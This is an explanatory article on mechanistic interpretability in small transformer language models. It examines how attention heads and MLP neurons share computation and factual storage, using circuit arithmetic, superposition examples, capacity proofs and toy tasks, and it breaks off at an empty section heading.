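# Separating what attention heads compute from what MLP neurons memorise in small transformer language models

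## What attention heads and MLP neurons do, and why their work is hard to separate

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. Attention heads and MLP neurons do nearly all the computation that produces these scores. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. MLP neurons, the units of the network's feed-forward layers (multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs), act on one position at a time. A common shorthand treats the heads as the model's wiring and the neurons as its memory, which stores fixed pairings learned in training, such as "after *Barack*, expect *Obama*".

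If attention heads only computed and MLP neurons only memorised, a researcher could sort a trained model's parts into two groups. Whether this is possible is a question for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts a person can follow. The natural place to try is a model small enough to study in full, from one-layer toy models to four-layer models with about 67 million parameters. Attention and MLP should be easiest to separate in these models, but the arithmetic of even a single layer makes it hard.

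### From tokens to scores

Much of the work on this subject takes its notation from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a 2021 paper by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic.

The model first converts each token to a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Let $t_j$ be the token at position $j$, written as a column of zeros with a single 1 in that token's slot. Its vector is $x_j = W_E t_j$, where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix. A token gets the same vector wherever it occurs, apart from some information about position, which the formulas below omit. The residual stream at position $j$ starts as this vector, and every attention head and MLP layer reads from it and adds to it. These components pass information to each other only through the residual stream.

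An attention head does two jobs, with separate weights for each. Its query and key weights set where it attends. Their product, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, is the head's QK circuit. It assigns a number to each pairing of the current position $i$ with a position $j$ at or before it, and the softmax function turns those numbers into attention weights:

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

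Here $d$ is the width of the head, often 64 or 128. The attention weights are positive and add up to one, so a head that attends more to one token attends less to the others. The value and output weights set what the head writes once it attends. Their product, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, is the OV circuit, and the head adds

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

to the residual stream at position $i$. The current token affects how much of each earlier vector arrives, through $A_{ij}$, and has no influence on what $W_{OV}$ does to that vector. Elhage and colleagues make the point with a thought experiment. Run the model once and record its attention weights. Then run it again with those weights frozen, and each head's output becomes a plain linear function of what it reads. A head that copies gives the simplest OV circuit of all: Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describe it as a map from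 "X" to "say X", so that attending to *Potter* raises the score of *Potter*.

The MLP layer comes next. Write $x'_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$ after all the heads have added their outputs. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, express the layer's output as a sum over its neurons:

$$\sum_u g\left(w^{\text{in}}_u \cdot x'_i\right) w^{\text{out}}_u$$

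Neuron $u$ measures how far the stream points along a fixed input direction, applies a nonlinear function $g$, and adds a fixed output direction to the stream, scaled by the result. A common choice for $g$ is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Ferrando and colleagues connect the formula to an earlier proposal by Geva and colleagues, who treated each neuron as an entry in a key-value memory, where the input direction detects a pattern and the output direction is what gets retrieved. In this sense, neurons resemble a store of associations. The formula contains no sum over positions.

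Finally, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the final vector into scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. These formulas omit bias terms and layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each component uses it. Elhage and colleagues fold the rescaling into the neighbouring weights, except for a factor that varies with the input.

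### A sum that does not divide the work

Every component adds to the stream and the unembedding is linear, so the scores of a one-layer model come apart into a sum:

$$\text{scores}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j \;+\; \sum_u g(a_u)\, W_U w^{\text{out}}_u$$

The first term is the direct path, which carries the current token's embedding straight to the unembedding, so it depends only on the current token. A model with no layers has only this term, and the best it can do is approximate bigram statistics, the frequencies with which one token follows another.

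The second term has one entry per head. The matrix $W_U W^h_{OV} W_E$ is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion cells, each holding how much attending to one token changes the score of another. Combined with the QK circuit, the table yields patterns that Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. These have the form [A] … [B] → [C], in which an earlier token A and the current token B together make C more likely. In a trained one-layer model, they found *Israel* … *K* → *nes* (the beginning of "Knesset") and *keep* … *in* → *mind*. Skip-trigrams only partly describe what a single head can do, because the competition between attention weights lets a head compute things that no list of skip-trigrams covers.

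The third term looks like the MLP's own share, and the appearance is misleading. The quantity $a_u$ is the input to neuron $u$, and it expands in the same way as the scores did:

$$a_u = w^{\text{in}}_u \cdot W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; w^{\text{in}}_u \cdot W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

So the MLP term also contains the heads' outputs. Because $g$ is nonlinear, the effect of a head's output through a neuron depends on the neuron's other inputs. If $g$ were linear, we could expand the term and assign each head a share of each neuron's effect.

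The sentence "Keep that in mind" illustrates this consequence. Suppose the model has read as far as *in* and is predicting *mind*. One neuron receives 1 from the embedding of *in* and another 1 from a vector that a head wrote after attending to *Keep*. The neuron has a threshold of 1.5 (a bias term, restored for this example), so its activation with ReLU is 0.5. Suppose its output direction adds 4 points to the score of *mind* per unit of activation, which makes 2 points here. Assume also that the head's vector has no direct effect on that score.

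Taken term by term, the sum credits the MLP with 2 points and the head with none. Ablation instead removes or replaces a component's output to see how the prediction changes. Removing the head's output leaves the neuron with an input of only 1, which is below its threshold, so the 2 points disappear. Removing the neuron's output also eliminates them. Each component therefore appears to account for the full 2 points, and the two ablation effects add up to 4. The numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever a neuron responds to a conjunction of the current token and an earlier one, and detecting conjunctions is one of the main uses of a threshold.

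### Moving a token and storing an association

Asking which part of the model is responsible for *mind* combines two questions, namely which component moved the information that *Keep* had occurred and which component's weights store the pairing of *Keep* … *in* with *mind*.

In a one-layer model, only attention heads can move information between positions. The embedding, the MLP and the unembedding each act on a single position, so anything at *in* that depends on *Keep* must have come through a head. In one experiment, *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) compares an attention-only network with one that relies on an MLP for storage. The second network still has one attention head, because without it no information would pass between tokens. An experimenter who removes attention and sees every context-dependent prediction fail therefore hasn't yet learned where the associations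 are stored.

The storage question stays open, and even this short sentence allows several answers.

The model may predict *mind* from *in* alone, without using *Keep*, because "in mind" is a common phrase. The direct path can store that pairing, and so can a neuron that responds to the embedding of *in*. Less obviously, a head can store it by attending from *in* to that same position, if its OV circuit turns *in* into a higher score for *mind*. Such a head moves nothing between positions and acts as a lookup table, which in the shorthand is a job only for neurons.

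Self-attending lookup does occur in practice. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) analyses a toy model with two heads, trained to reproduce skip-trigrams that all begin with the same token. In the extracted algorithm, one head attends from the current token to itself and raises the score of whatever would complete the skip-trigram, while the other head cancels this increase if the earlier token is missing. For ordinary language, the evidence comes from a larger model with 18 layers. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute network to reproduce the output of an attention layer with many simple features, each with its own attention pattern. Some of those features attended only to the current token, which the researchers took as a sign that heads do some local computation. There were far fewer of these features than when the substitute also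 had to reproduce the MLP, so local computation is probably a minor part of what heads do. The researchers present the report as preliminary.

Training does not force a model to store such a pairing in one place. Elhage and colleagues note that in models with layers, the direct path stops matching the bigram statistics and instead represents whatever the other components do not already predict. A small entry for *in* → *mind* in $W_U W_E$ might therefore mean that the model never learned the phrase, or that a neuron or a head attending to the current token already predicts it.

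Alternatively, one head may both move the information and make the prediction. It attends from *in* back to *Keep*, and its OV circuit converts *Keep* directly into a higher score for *mind*, without using any MLP neurons. In models without MLP layers, every prediction that depends on context has to work this way, and there is reason to think that heads keep the ability in bigger models that do have MLPs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) describes a study by Geva and colleagues, on models of more than a billion parameters, which suggested that an attention head's weights can perform factual recall, with the OV circuit reading in a country and writing out its capital.

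Even here, "the head stores the association" is too coarse, because the pairing is split between two circuits. The OV circuit responds to *Keep* alone, and the condition that the current token be *in* is in the QK circuit. Elhage and colleagues estimated, from a summary statistic of the OV circuits, that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model did a significant amount of copying. In a copying head, the OV circuit holds only a general rule to repeat the attended token. The learned knowledge is in the QK circuit, which directs attention to tokens that could plausibly come next. In one of their examples, " Ralph" with a space before it is a single token, but "Ralph" without the space is split into *R* and *alph*. Some heads attend from *R* back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the score of *alph*. The weights that pick out " Ralph" as a likely completion of *R* are therefore in the QK circuit,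 which supposedly only decides where to look.

In the remaining case, a head moves the information and an MLP neuron turns it into a prediction, as in the arithmetic above. The head writes a vector that means roughly "*keep* occurred earlier", the neuron detects this together with *in*, and the neuron's output makes *mind* more likely. The shorthand is right here, because the head does the moving and the MLP holds the pairing. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a related arrangement in larger models with many layers, where certain heads pass along the argument of a factual query and the next MLP amplifies or suppresses what particular heads have written. That MLP works more as a filter on the heads' output than as a lookup table, so movement followed by an MLP step does not necessarily mean that the MLP holds the fact.

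A model can combine these routes. In a trained model, the score for *mind* may come a little from the bigram, more from a head that links *Keep* to *mind*, and even more from a neuron that activates only when both cues are present.

### Superposition, in neurons and in heads

A neuron or head often serves several unrelated functions, although the discussion so far has assumed that each has only one. Such neurons and heads are called polysemantic. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions, causing some interference between features. A feature here is any property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in Korean".

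Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the effect in tiny networks that had to squeeze a list of features through a smaller number of dimensions and then recover it. Their case of three features in two dimensions fits on a sheet of paper. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement gives them directions that form an equilateral triangle:

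$$v_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

We can store some features by adding up their directions, and recover them by taking the dot product of the sum with each of the three directions and applying ReLU. When only the first feature is present, the dot products are 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which is exactly right. When more than one feature is present, the recovered values contain errors, which are the interference. With the first two present, the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, so both features come back at half strength. With all three present, their directions cancel and every recovered value is 0.

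Whether it helps to represent three features in two dimensions depends on how often the features occur together. If each is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about 0.7% of inputs, so the network can represent an extra feature with only rare mistakes. On the measure that Elhage and colleagues use, each feature in the triangle occupies two-thirds of a dimension. The nonlinearity is essential, because a purely linear network does best to keep the two most important features and drop the third.

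The dimensions of an MLP layer are its neurons, and when features don't align with individual neurons, each neuron responds to a mixture of features. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, cite earlier work by Bricken and colleagues on a one-layer model, where single neurons responded to mixtures that included academic citations and Korean text. Superposition is still a hypothesis about real language models. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, call it a useful working hypothesis that may prove false.

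Attention heads might also exhibit superposition. In its May 2023 notes, Anthropic defines an attentional feature as a relationship between a pair of tokens that corresponds to a linear combination of heads attending from one to the other. One head or several together may express the feature. In attention superposition, a model would implement more attentional features than there are heads, with features spread over several heads.

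The pressure towards it comes from the division between QK and OV circuits. Suppose that a model has to learn *keep* … *in* → *mind*, *keep* … *at* → *bay* and *keep* … *under* → *wraps*. All three attend back to *keep*, and an OV circuit makes the same use of *keep* whichever token the attention came from. A single head that raises *mind* after *keep* … *in* and *bay* after *keep* … *at* will therefore raise *bay* in the first context and *mind* in the second as well. Three heads, one for each phrase, would solve the problem. But two can manage, if they share the work. Let the first head's OV circuit respond to *keep* by adding 1 to *mind*, −1 to *bay* and 0.5 to *wraps*, and the second head's by adding −1, 1 and 0.5. Let each head write nothing when it attends elsewhere. The attention weights then select the right answer:

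| Current token | Head 1's attention to *keep* | Head 2's attention to *keep* | Score of *mind* | Score of *bay* | Score of *wraps* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *in* | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| *at* | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| *under* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The correct continuation has the highest score in every row, although interference gives *wraps* some stray half-points. The score of *mind* follows the first head's attention minus the second's, while the score of *wraps* follows their average, so each of these features is a combination of the two heads. Someone who studied only the first head would see it attend from *under* to *keep* and raise the score of *mind*, and would record a skip-trigram, *keep* … *under* → *mind*, that the full model does not implement. This table was made by hand, but Anthropic's researchers also concluded from small models they trained that a circuit in superposition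 can mislead anyone who interprets only part of it.

He and colleagues, who call attentional features "attention units", describe two signs to look for: one unit spread across several heads, and one head that contains several units. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) gives a reason to expect both in larger models, which is that a language model probably knows many more kinds of fact than it has heads, but leaves the search for clear examples to future work. In small models, Thaman, Rigg and colleagues examined superposition among heads in a toy model of addition, and looked for superposition among neurons in TinyStories, a set of language models trained on short machine-written stories (*Experiments in Superposition*).

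The first of the two signs is weaker evidence than it looks, because heads can also be redundant. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) includes a two-layer model with four heads in each layer, trained on a task that calls for induction, which means finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting whatever followed it. In the first layer, one head did most of the attending to the previous token. In the second layer, the induction behaviour was distributed across different heads, and the attention maps alone did not show which of them mattered. Four heads that share one job do not lack capacity, so sharing alone does not show superposition. A researcher also has to find more attentional features than heads.

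## What each component can compute and store in principle

In theory, attention weights and embeddings can store facts at about the same rate as MLP weights, so capacity alone does not justify treating heads as wiring and neurons as memory. These results come mostly from one-layer models. They use facts as examples of associations because a fact such as "the capital of France is Paris" is easy to count. Neurons are also not the only components that can perform nonlinear computation.

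### How a weight matrix stores facts

Language models store knowledge roughly in proportion to their size. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on controlled sets of facts and measured about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. This measurement does not show which parameters store the knowledge. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024), Nichani, Lee and Bietti proved that attention weights and MLP weights can each store a number of facts nearly proportional to their own parameter count.

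Both of their schemes use an associative memory, which stores many pairings in one matrix by adding them together. Let $D$ be the width of the residual stream. Give every input $x$ a random vector $e_x$ of length 1, and every answer $y$ a random vector $u_y$ of length 1. To store $K$ pairings $x \to f(x)$, add up one matrix per pairing:

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top$$

To look up $x$, multiply the matrix by $e_x$:

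$$W e_x = u_{f(x)} + \sum_{z \neq x} (e_z \cdot e_x)\, u_{f(z)}$$

The first term is the right answer. The sum that follows is interference from all the other pairings, and it stays small because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The model then outputs the answer whose vector best matches the result.

Nichani and colleagues calculate that the right answer's score exceeds any given wrong answer's by 1 on average, with a variance of roughly $2/D + 2K/D^2$. For a width of $D = 512$ and $K = 3{,}000$ pairings, the standard deviation is about 0.16, roughly a sixth of the average lead. Exactly perpendicular vectors would remove the interference but limit the matrix to 512 pairings. Storing more requires superposition, here of facts rather than features. If no two inputs share an answer, $K$ can grow in proportion to $D^2$, the number of weights in the matrix, up to logarithmic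 factors.

A head's OV circuit is a matrix of this kind, but its rank is at most the head's width $d$, so it can store on the order of $dD$ pairings. An MLP with $m$ neurons can store on the order of $mD$. Its nonlinearity helps by raising each overlap $e_z \cdot e_x$ to a higher power, which shrinks the small overlaps much more than the large one.

In the MLP version, each neuron's output weights are a sum over all the pairings, so every neuron stores a little of every fact, rather than acting as a separate entry in a key-value memory. A researcher could therefore find no single neuron that holds "Paris", even though the MLP stores the fact. According to *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), models that store facts in individual neurons use their capacity less efficiently.

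### The same facts in attention or in the MLP

To compare the two stores, Nichani and colleagues devised a small test of factual recall. Each prompt contains one subject, such as *France*, and one relation, such as *capital*, among noise tokens. The model has to name the answer at a marker at the end. With $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, there are $NR$ facts to learn. The proofs assume that no two relations share an answer.

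A model without an MLP can solve this task by adding the outputs of its attention heads. The QK circuits make the heads attend to subjects and relations and ignore the noise. The OV circuits map *France* to the sum of all answers about France, and *capital* to the sum of all capitals. *Paris* is the only answer in both sums, so it is counted twice in the total, and every other answer is counted at most once. Storing all the facts this way takes a number of attention weights roughly proportional to $NR$. The width of the residual stream must be at least about the number of relations or the number of possible answers to one relation, whichever is larger.

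A model with an MLP can store the facts in its neurons. The heads again find the subject and the relation, but they only copy the two vectors to the final position, where the MLP maps their sum to the answer. Storing the facts this way takes a number of MLP weights roughly proportional to $NR$. The heads still need enough capacity to distinguish subjects and relations from noise, however large the MLP is.

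The MLP has an advantage partly because a designer can add neurons without widening the rest of the network. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026), which analyses a simplified version of the task, notes that this keeps capacity large even when the residual stream is narrow. The MLP's weakness is that it depends on the attention heads' output. *MLPs are Hebbians* proves that a transformer block can store facts at the best possible rate, but the proof requires a bound on the noise in the attention layer's output.

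Nichani and colleagues also trained models on the task, with many different ratios of attention to MLP weights. For each model, they searched for the largest set of facts it could learn with at least 99% accuracy. The number of facts grew in proportion to the total number of parameters, whatever the ratio. In a separate test with 32 subjects and 32 relations (1,024 facts), they could move parameters from the MLP to attention while accuracy stayed near 100%. The exchange failed only when attention became too small to find the subject and relation.

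Total size mattered more than the size of either part, which suggests that the trained models stored facts in both parts. This is an inference from sizes and accuracies. The researchers did not trace individual facts to individual weights, and they leave that for later work.

### Facts in the embeddings

These proofs treat the embeddings as random and fixed, whereas a real model learns them. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) allowed the embeddings to carry information and found that the facts then need not be stored in either the attention weights or the MLP.

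Their task is harder in that all relations share the same pool of $N$ answers, so one city can be the birthplace of one person and the workplace of another. Voting no longer works, because every relation would vote for every answer. Instead, they give each answer a code of $6 \log_2 N$ entries, each +1 or −1, and build a subject's embedding by stacking the codes of its $R$ answers in blocks. With 4,096 subjects and 8 relations, a code has 72 entries and an embedding has 577. The last entry of the embedding holds the relation's number when the token is a relation. Each subject's embedding already contains every fact about it, so the rest of the model only has to pick out a block.

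An MLP can do the picking with a number of neurons on the order of $R \log N$. One head attends equally to the subject and the relation, so that the stream at the relation token contains the whole stack together with the relation's number $j$. For each block $\ell$, the MLP computes a penalty $p = 2|\ell - j|$, which is 0 for the wanted block and at least 2 for every other. It then transforms each entry $v$ of the block into

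$$\operatorname{ReLU}(v - p) - \operatorname{ReLU}(-v - p)$$

If $p$ is 0, the result is $v$. If $p$ is 2 or more, both terms are 0, because $|v|$ is never larger than 1. Adding up the blocks leaves only the code of the right answer. The MLP works as a selector and would need no change if all the facts changed.

Attention can do the same job without any neurons, for example in a single layer with one head per relation. When the relation is $j$, the head for $j$ attends from the relation token to the subject, and its OV circuit copies block $j$. For any other relation, the head attends to the relation token itself, where those blocks are empty, so it copies nothing.

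Another version needs only two heads per layer, but $1 + \log_2 R$ layers for $R$ relations. The first layer copies the whole stack to the relation token. Each later layer reads one binary digit of the relation's number and erases the blocks of all relations with a different digit. One head erases when the digit is 1 and the other when it is 0. The idle head attends to a start-of-text token and adds nothing. Eight relations take four layers, one to copy the stack and three to cut it from eight blocks to four, then two, then one.

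The researchers then trained one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With learned embeddings, a width of 128 was enough to memorise up to 16 relations perfectly. With frozen random embeddings, 16 relations required a width of 512. To find out what the MLP had learned, they froze it, drew a new set of facts and computed subject embeddings that would encode them. The frozen MLP answered many of the new questions correctly without retraining, which an MLP that had stored the old facts could not have done. When they repeated the test on models trained with frozen embeddings, accuracy was near chance.

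The models' mistakes also fit this account. In a model too narrow to learn everything, with 59% accuracy, 84% of the errors were answers to a different question about the same subject, compared with 39% for a frozen-embedding model of similar accuracy. But all of this evidence concerns the MLP as selector. The main experiments fixed the attention to be uniform, and every model had an MLP, so the two attention-only versions remain untested.

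In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the narrowest one-layer, one-head transformer that could memorise a given number of random facts. The required width grew only logarithmically with the number of facts. For 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, the attention and MLP layers together had 4,617 weights. Naming one entity out of 16,640 takes about 14 bits, so the facts amount to some 700,000 bits. At 32 bits per weight, 4,617 weights can hold fewer than 150,000 bits. Most of the information must therefore have been in the embedding table, which accounted for 99% of the parameters. Overall, the model stored about 2 bits per parameter, the same rate as in *Physics of Language Models*.

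In another experiment, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 and shrank the embedding table by using fewer entities and more relations. The width the model needed rose from 6 with 9,216 entities to about 46 with 144 entities. With 144 entities, the table had roughly 9,600 parameters and the attention and MLP layers had about 26,000. Where the model stores the facts therefore depends partly on how many rows the table has.

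An ordinary language model has a fixed vocabulary, and most names take several tokens, so it cannot give each entity its own row in the embedding matrix. Embeddings can still store much of the factual information in a small model. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer model with 7.3 million parameters on about 184,000 simple sentences about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, using whole words as tokens. The model recalled 99.4% of a sample. They then fitted linear maps from subjects to answers and tested them on held-out subjects. The maps gave the right answer 71% of the time from the embeddings and 52% of the time from the residual stream after the attention and MLP layers.

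### Attention-only models that memorise pairs of tokens

Removing the MLP tests more directly whether heads can memorise. *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers* (2023), an early capacity proof, found that adding heads always increases memorisation capacity, while widening them helps only until their width reaches the length of the context. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* improves on that proof for language models, showing that one attention layer with $H$ heads of width $d$ can memorise at least $Hd + D$ arbitrary associations between a sequence and its next token, for contexts of any length.

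The Paris researchers trained such models on a vocabulary of 50 tokens. They assigned a next token to each of the 2,500 possible pairs of input tokens, so the model had no rule to learn and could only memorise. The proof guarantees that a model with 20 heads of width 10 and a residual stream of the same width can memorise 210 of these pairs. The number of pairs the trained models memorised grew much faster than the guarantee, rising linearly with the number of heads and with the square of their width.

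When the heads were as wide as the residual stream, the number of associations per head grew at a rate between the square and the cube of that width. In further experiments with larger models, it appeared to grow only with the square. A head of this shape has $4D^2$ weights, so growth with the square would mean a fixed number of associations per weight, the same scaling that Nichani and colleagues derived by a different method.

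The researchers also compared the attention-only model with a one-head transformer that had an MLP and the same number of parameters. The attention-only model memorised more, at least with a limited training budget. They attribute this to the MLP's slower training and expect the model with the MLP to memorise more when models are large and train for long enough, which theory supports.

Attention heads can store associations together without each head storing its own share. In a model with five tokens, three heads and no MLP, attention had to store the associations, but no single head accounted for a clean subset of the answers. In some training runs one head contributed most to a given answer, in others two heads produced it together, and in others there was no visible pattern. Training the heads one after another, so that each had to correct the errors of the earlier ones, gave lower accuracy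 than training them together.

### Building a neuron out of an attention head

If a head can do whatever a neuron does, then the type of component says little about the type of work. Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, proved that this is possible, for neurons with a particular kind of activation function. The simplest case is SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU:

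$$\operatorname{SiLU}(a) = a\,\sigma(a), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a}}$$

Take a neuron with input direction $w^{\text{in}}$ and output direction $w^{\text{out}}$, and let $a = w^{\text{in}} \cdot x$ be its input. Now build a head of width 1 that can attend to only two places, its own position and a constant extra token, which Huben and Morris call the bias token. Choose the QK circuit so that the head's score is 0 for its own position and $-a$ for the bias token. The softmax then gives its own position the weight

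$$\frac{e^0}{e^0 + e^{-a}} = \sigma(a)$$

The OV circuit can make the head write $a\,w^{\text{out}}$ when it attends to its own position and nothing when it attends to the bias token. The head's output is then $\sigma(a)\,a\,w^{\text{out}}$, which is exactly the neuron's output. With an input of 2, the head puts 88% of its attention on its own position and writes $1.76\,w^{\text{out}}$. With an input of −2, it puts 12% there and writes $-0.24\,w^{\text{out}}$.

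With its input and output rescaled, the same head can approximate ReLU to any desired accuracy and GELU, another common activation function, to within about 0.02. Replacing every neuron with such heads turns a whole transformer into an attention-only one. Neurons cannot replace attention heads in turn, because a neuron cannot move information between tokens.

Each layer of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, has 96 attention heads, and converting its MLP neurons into heads would add 49,152 more. The new heads also need an unusual restriction on where they may attend. Huben and Morris show how to build this restriction into the QK weights, but they estimate that doing so in a version of GPT-2 with about 1.5 billion parameters would require a constant of over a billion. Ordinary training would not produce such weights. The proof still shows that an MLP neuron is equivalent to a very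 narrow attention head that attends only to its own position and a constant.

### Four strings that skip-trigrams cannot handle

In the example of *Keep that in mind*, a neuron with a threshold detected the conjunction. Attention heads can detect conjunctions too, even conjunctions of two earlier tokens. Interpretability researchers have demonstrated this with a task in which the only texts are the four strings ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model reads the first three characters and must predict the fourth, which is T if A comes with C or B comes with D, and F otherwise. This pattern is known as exclusive or (XOR).

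No set of skip-trigrams can solve this task if their effects simply add up. The current token is always Q, so each skip-trigram can respond to just one of the two characters that vary. Let $s_A$ be the amount that the presence of A adds to T's lead over F, define $s_B$, $s_C$ and $s_D$ likewise, and let $k$ be the contribution of Q. The four strings require

$$s_A + s_C + k > 0, \qquad s_B + s_D + k > 0$$

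$$s_A + s_D + k < 0, \qquad s_B + s_C + k < 0$$

Adding the two inequalities in the first row shows that $s_A + s_B + s_C + s_D + 2k$ is positive. Adding the two in the second row shows that the same quantity is negative, so no choice of amounts can satisfy all four inequalities.

An attention layer with two heads solves the task easily. The table gives each head's pre-softmax attention score from Q to each possible token, and what the head writes if it attends to that token.

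| Token | Head 1: score | Head 1: effect | Head 2: score | Head 2: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | very low | none | very high | none |
| B | very high | none | very low | none |
| C | 0 | raises T | 0 | raises F |
| D | 0 | raises F | 0 | raises T |
| Q | very low | none | very low | none |

If the string begins with A, the first head attends to C or D rather than A, which makes the correct answer more likely, T for C and F for D. The second head attends only to A and writes nothing. If the string begins with B, the heads swap roles and the second one supplies the answer, F for C and T for D.

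The softmax makes this possible because the weight on C depends on every token's score, not only its own. Suppose that the "very high" score is 10. In the first head, C receives almost all the attention after A, but only $1/(1 + e^{10})$ of it, or about 0.005%, after B. The first character has no effect of its own on the prediction, but it switches the effect of the second on or off. A model whose attention weights were the same for every string could not solve the task, because its heads would be linear.

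Reading the weights entry by entry would miss this. The first head appears to contain the skip-trigram C … Q → T and the second head C … Q → F, with equal scores, so they seem to cancel. The high score for B in the first head looks pointless, because the head writes nothing when it attends to B. A language model could use the same mechanism on ordinary text. For instance, a head that predicts related nouns in news articles might have no effect in computer code because it attends to programming keywords and writes nothing.

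Defenders of the skip-trigram description reply that the example shows competition between skip-trigrams. They argue that the pairs of entries in the QK and OV circuits are still the right units, and that the QK entries already record which skip-trigram prevails when several are present. They compare this to protein binding, where a protein with a higher affinity can block one with a lower affinity, but a table of affinities still describes both correctly.

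The reply is right that the weights contain everything needed to compute the output for any text. It is also incompatible with the simplest reading, in which each skip-trigram contributes a fixed amount regardless of the rest of the text. How much this matters in practice depends on how often trained heads use such competition. Informal attempts to describe a trained one-layer model as a collection of bigrams and skip-trigrams achieved a fair but not excellent match. The example became part of a wider dispute over studying models on a chosen distribution of text.

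The four strings also show a limit of the voting scheme for facts. If A and B are subjects, C and D are relations, and T and F are the answers, then both relations share the same answers, a case that the proof by Nichani and colleagues excludes. Voting fails here because votes add up just as skip-trigrams do. The one-head-per-relation design of Ravfogel and colleagues handles shared answers by making each head's attention depend on the relation, with the softmax again supplying the nonlinearity.

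### From possible weights to trained weights

Each of these constructions proves that some setting of the weights can perform the required computation or store the required facts. We therefore can't assume that a prediction comes from the MLP because it depends on a memorised fact, or from a neuron because it depends on a conjunction. But the constructions give no reason to think that training finds those weights.

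Results about training exist only for much simpler models. Nichani and colleagues proved that training a single attention head with no softmax, orthogonal embeddings and no MLP eventually stores all the facts in the head. When there are many more subjects than relations, the model first goes through a stage where it uses only the relation, so it answers a question about the capital of France with the capital of a random country. Because the model has no MLP, the proof doesn't show whether training would store facts in the head or the MLP if both were available.

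The width a model needs also depends on how it is trained. Basareh and colleagues found that width grew logarithmically with the number of facts, but only after an extensive search over training settings. When they tuned just the learning rate and batch size, the same architecture needed a width that grew roughly as the three-quarter power of the number of facts of the same kind. The efficient solution existed in both cases, but the less careful training did not find it.

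Lower bounds are more informative about trained models because they hold for every setting of the weights. For example, if a model has learned 700,000 bits of random facts, a component with 4,617 weights is too small to store them all. This argument can rule out a component only if it is small enough. In most language models, both the attention layers and the MLPs are large enough to hold a given fact, so capacity is not enough to determine which one stores it.

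An experimenter can instead replace the suspected store of facts and check whether the model's answers change. Dugan and colleagues did this in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025). They trained a transformer on a recall task, then swapped its MLP for one that held a different set of facts. The answers matched the new MLP's facts more than 99% of the time, which would not have happened if the model had memorised the original facts in its attention weights. However, the researchers had modified the transformer in several ways. They had tied its embeddings to the MLP's, removed the residual connections and frozen the normalisation before the MLP. They had also fixed the attention layer's value and output matrices to the identity, so the heads could still move information but lacked the weights in which they could have stored the facts.

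## Toy models with more attention patterns than heads

Researchers built toy models of attention superposition to find out what happens when a model has more attention patterns to learn than it has heads. Most of these toy models have no MLP, so they don't show how a model divides work between heads and neurons. They instead test an assumption behind any comparison of the two, that each head has its own job.

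### Skip-trigrams that one head cannot combine

In May 2023, Anthropic researchers trained small one-layer transformers on random sequences of tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than they would by chance. The embeddings and unembeddings were trivial, in effect giving each token its own slot in the residual stream, so the heads had to learn everything.

The researchers concentrated on "OV-incoherent" skip-trigrams, where several current tokens attend back to the same earlier token but each requires a different prediction. An example is the pair [0] … [1] → [4] and [0] … [2] → [5]. One head cannot handle both, for the same reason it could not handle both *keep* … *in* and *keep* … *at*. Its OV circuit writes the same output after attending to [0], whether the current token is [1] or [2], and the QK circuit can change the size of that output but not its direction.

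When there were more of these skip-trigrams than heads, the trained models encoded each one in at least two heads. Anthropic interpreted this as attention superposition. But the diagrams of which tokens attend to which were readable only for a handful of skip-trigrams, and the researchers did not yet know what algorithm the models had learned.

### A lookup and a cancellation

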